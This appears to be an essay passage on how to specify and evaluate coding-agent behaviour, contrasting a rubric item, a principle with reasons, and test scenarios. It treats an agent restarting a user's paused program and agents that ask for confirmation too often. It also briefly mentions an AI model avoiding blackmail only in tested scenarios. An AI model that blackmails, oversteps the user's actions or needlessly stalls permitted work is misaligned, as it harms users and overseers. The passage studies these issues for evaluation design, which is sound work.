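The rubric item is the easiest to apply, but it leaves out the reason behind it, so it doesn't cover similar cases. An agent could follow it perfectly and still restart a program that the user had paused to look for a bug. The grader also needs to know which file was open at the time. The finished code would not show this, so the developer would have to log the state of the editor.

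The principle covers the paused program, but it is vague about when to ask. If the user wants to rename a function that appears in 40 files, one of which is open, most programmers would probably expect the agent to go ahead. Agents that kept asking for confirmation annoyed some programmers in the session logs. The reason given in the principle is also a guess. The observers recorded the programmer's irritation but not its cause. He may have lost some work, lost his place or disliked the intrusion. Somebody would have to ask him, or programmers like him, before teaching the reason to a model.

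The test scenario gives a clear result, and a developer can run it on every new model. But it covers only the situation its author thought of, and a simulated user does not get irritated. If the developer also trains on many similar scenarios, the agent may learn only to look out for open files, as Claude seems to have learned to avoid blackmail without behaving better elsewhere.

A developer could reduce that risk by training on the principle, with reasons that programmers have confirmed, and keeping the scenarios for testing. Some of those scenarios should not involve an open file, because an agent that leaves an open file alone but restarts a paused program has learned the example without learning the reason behind it.
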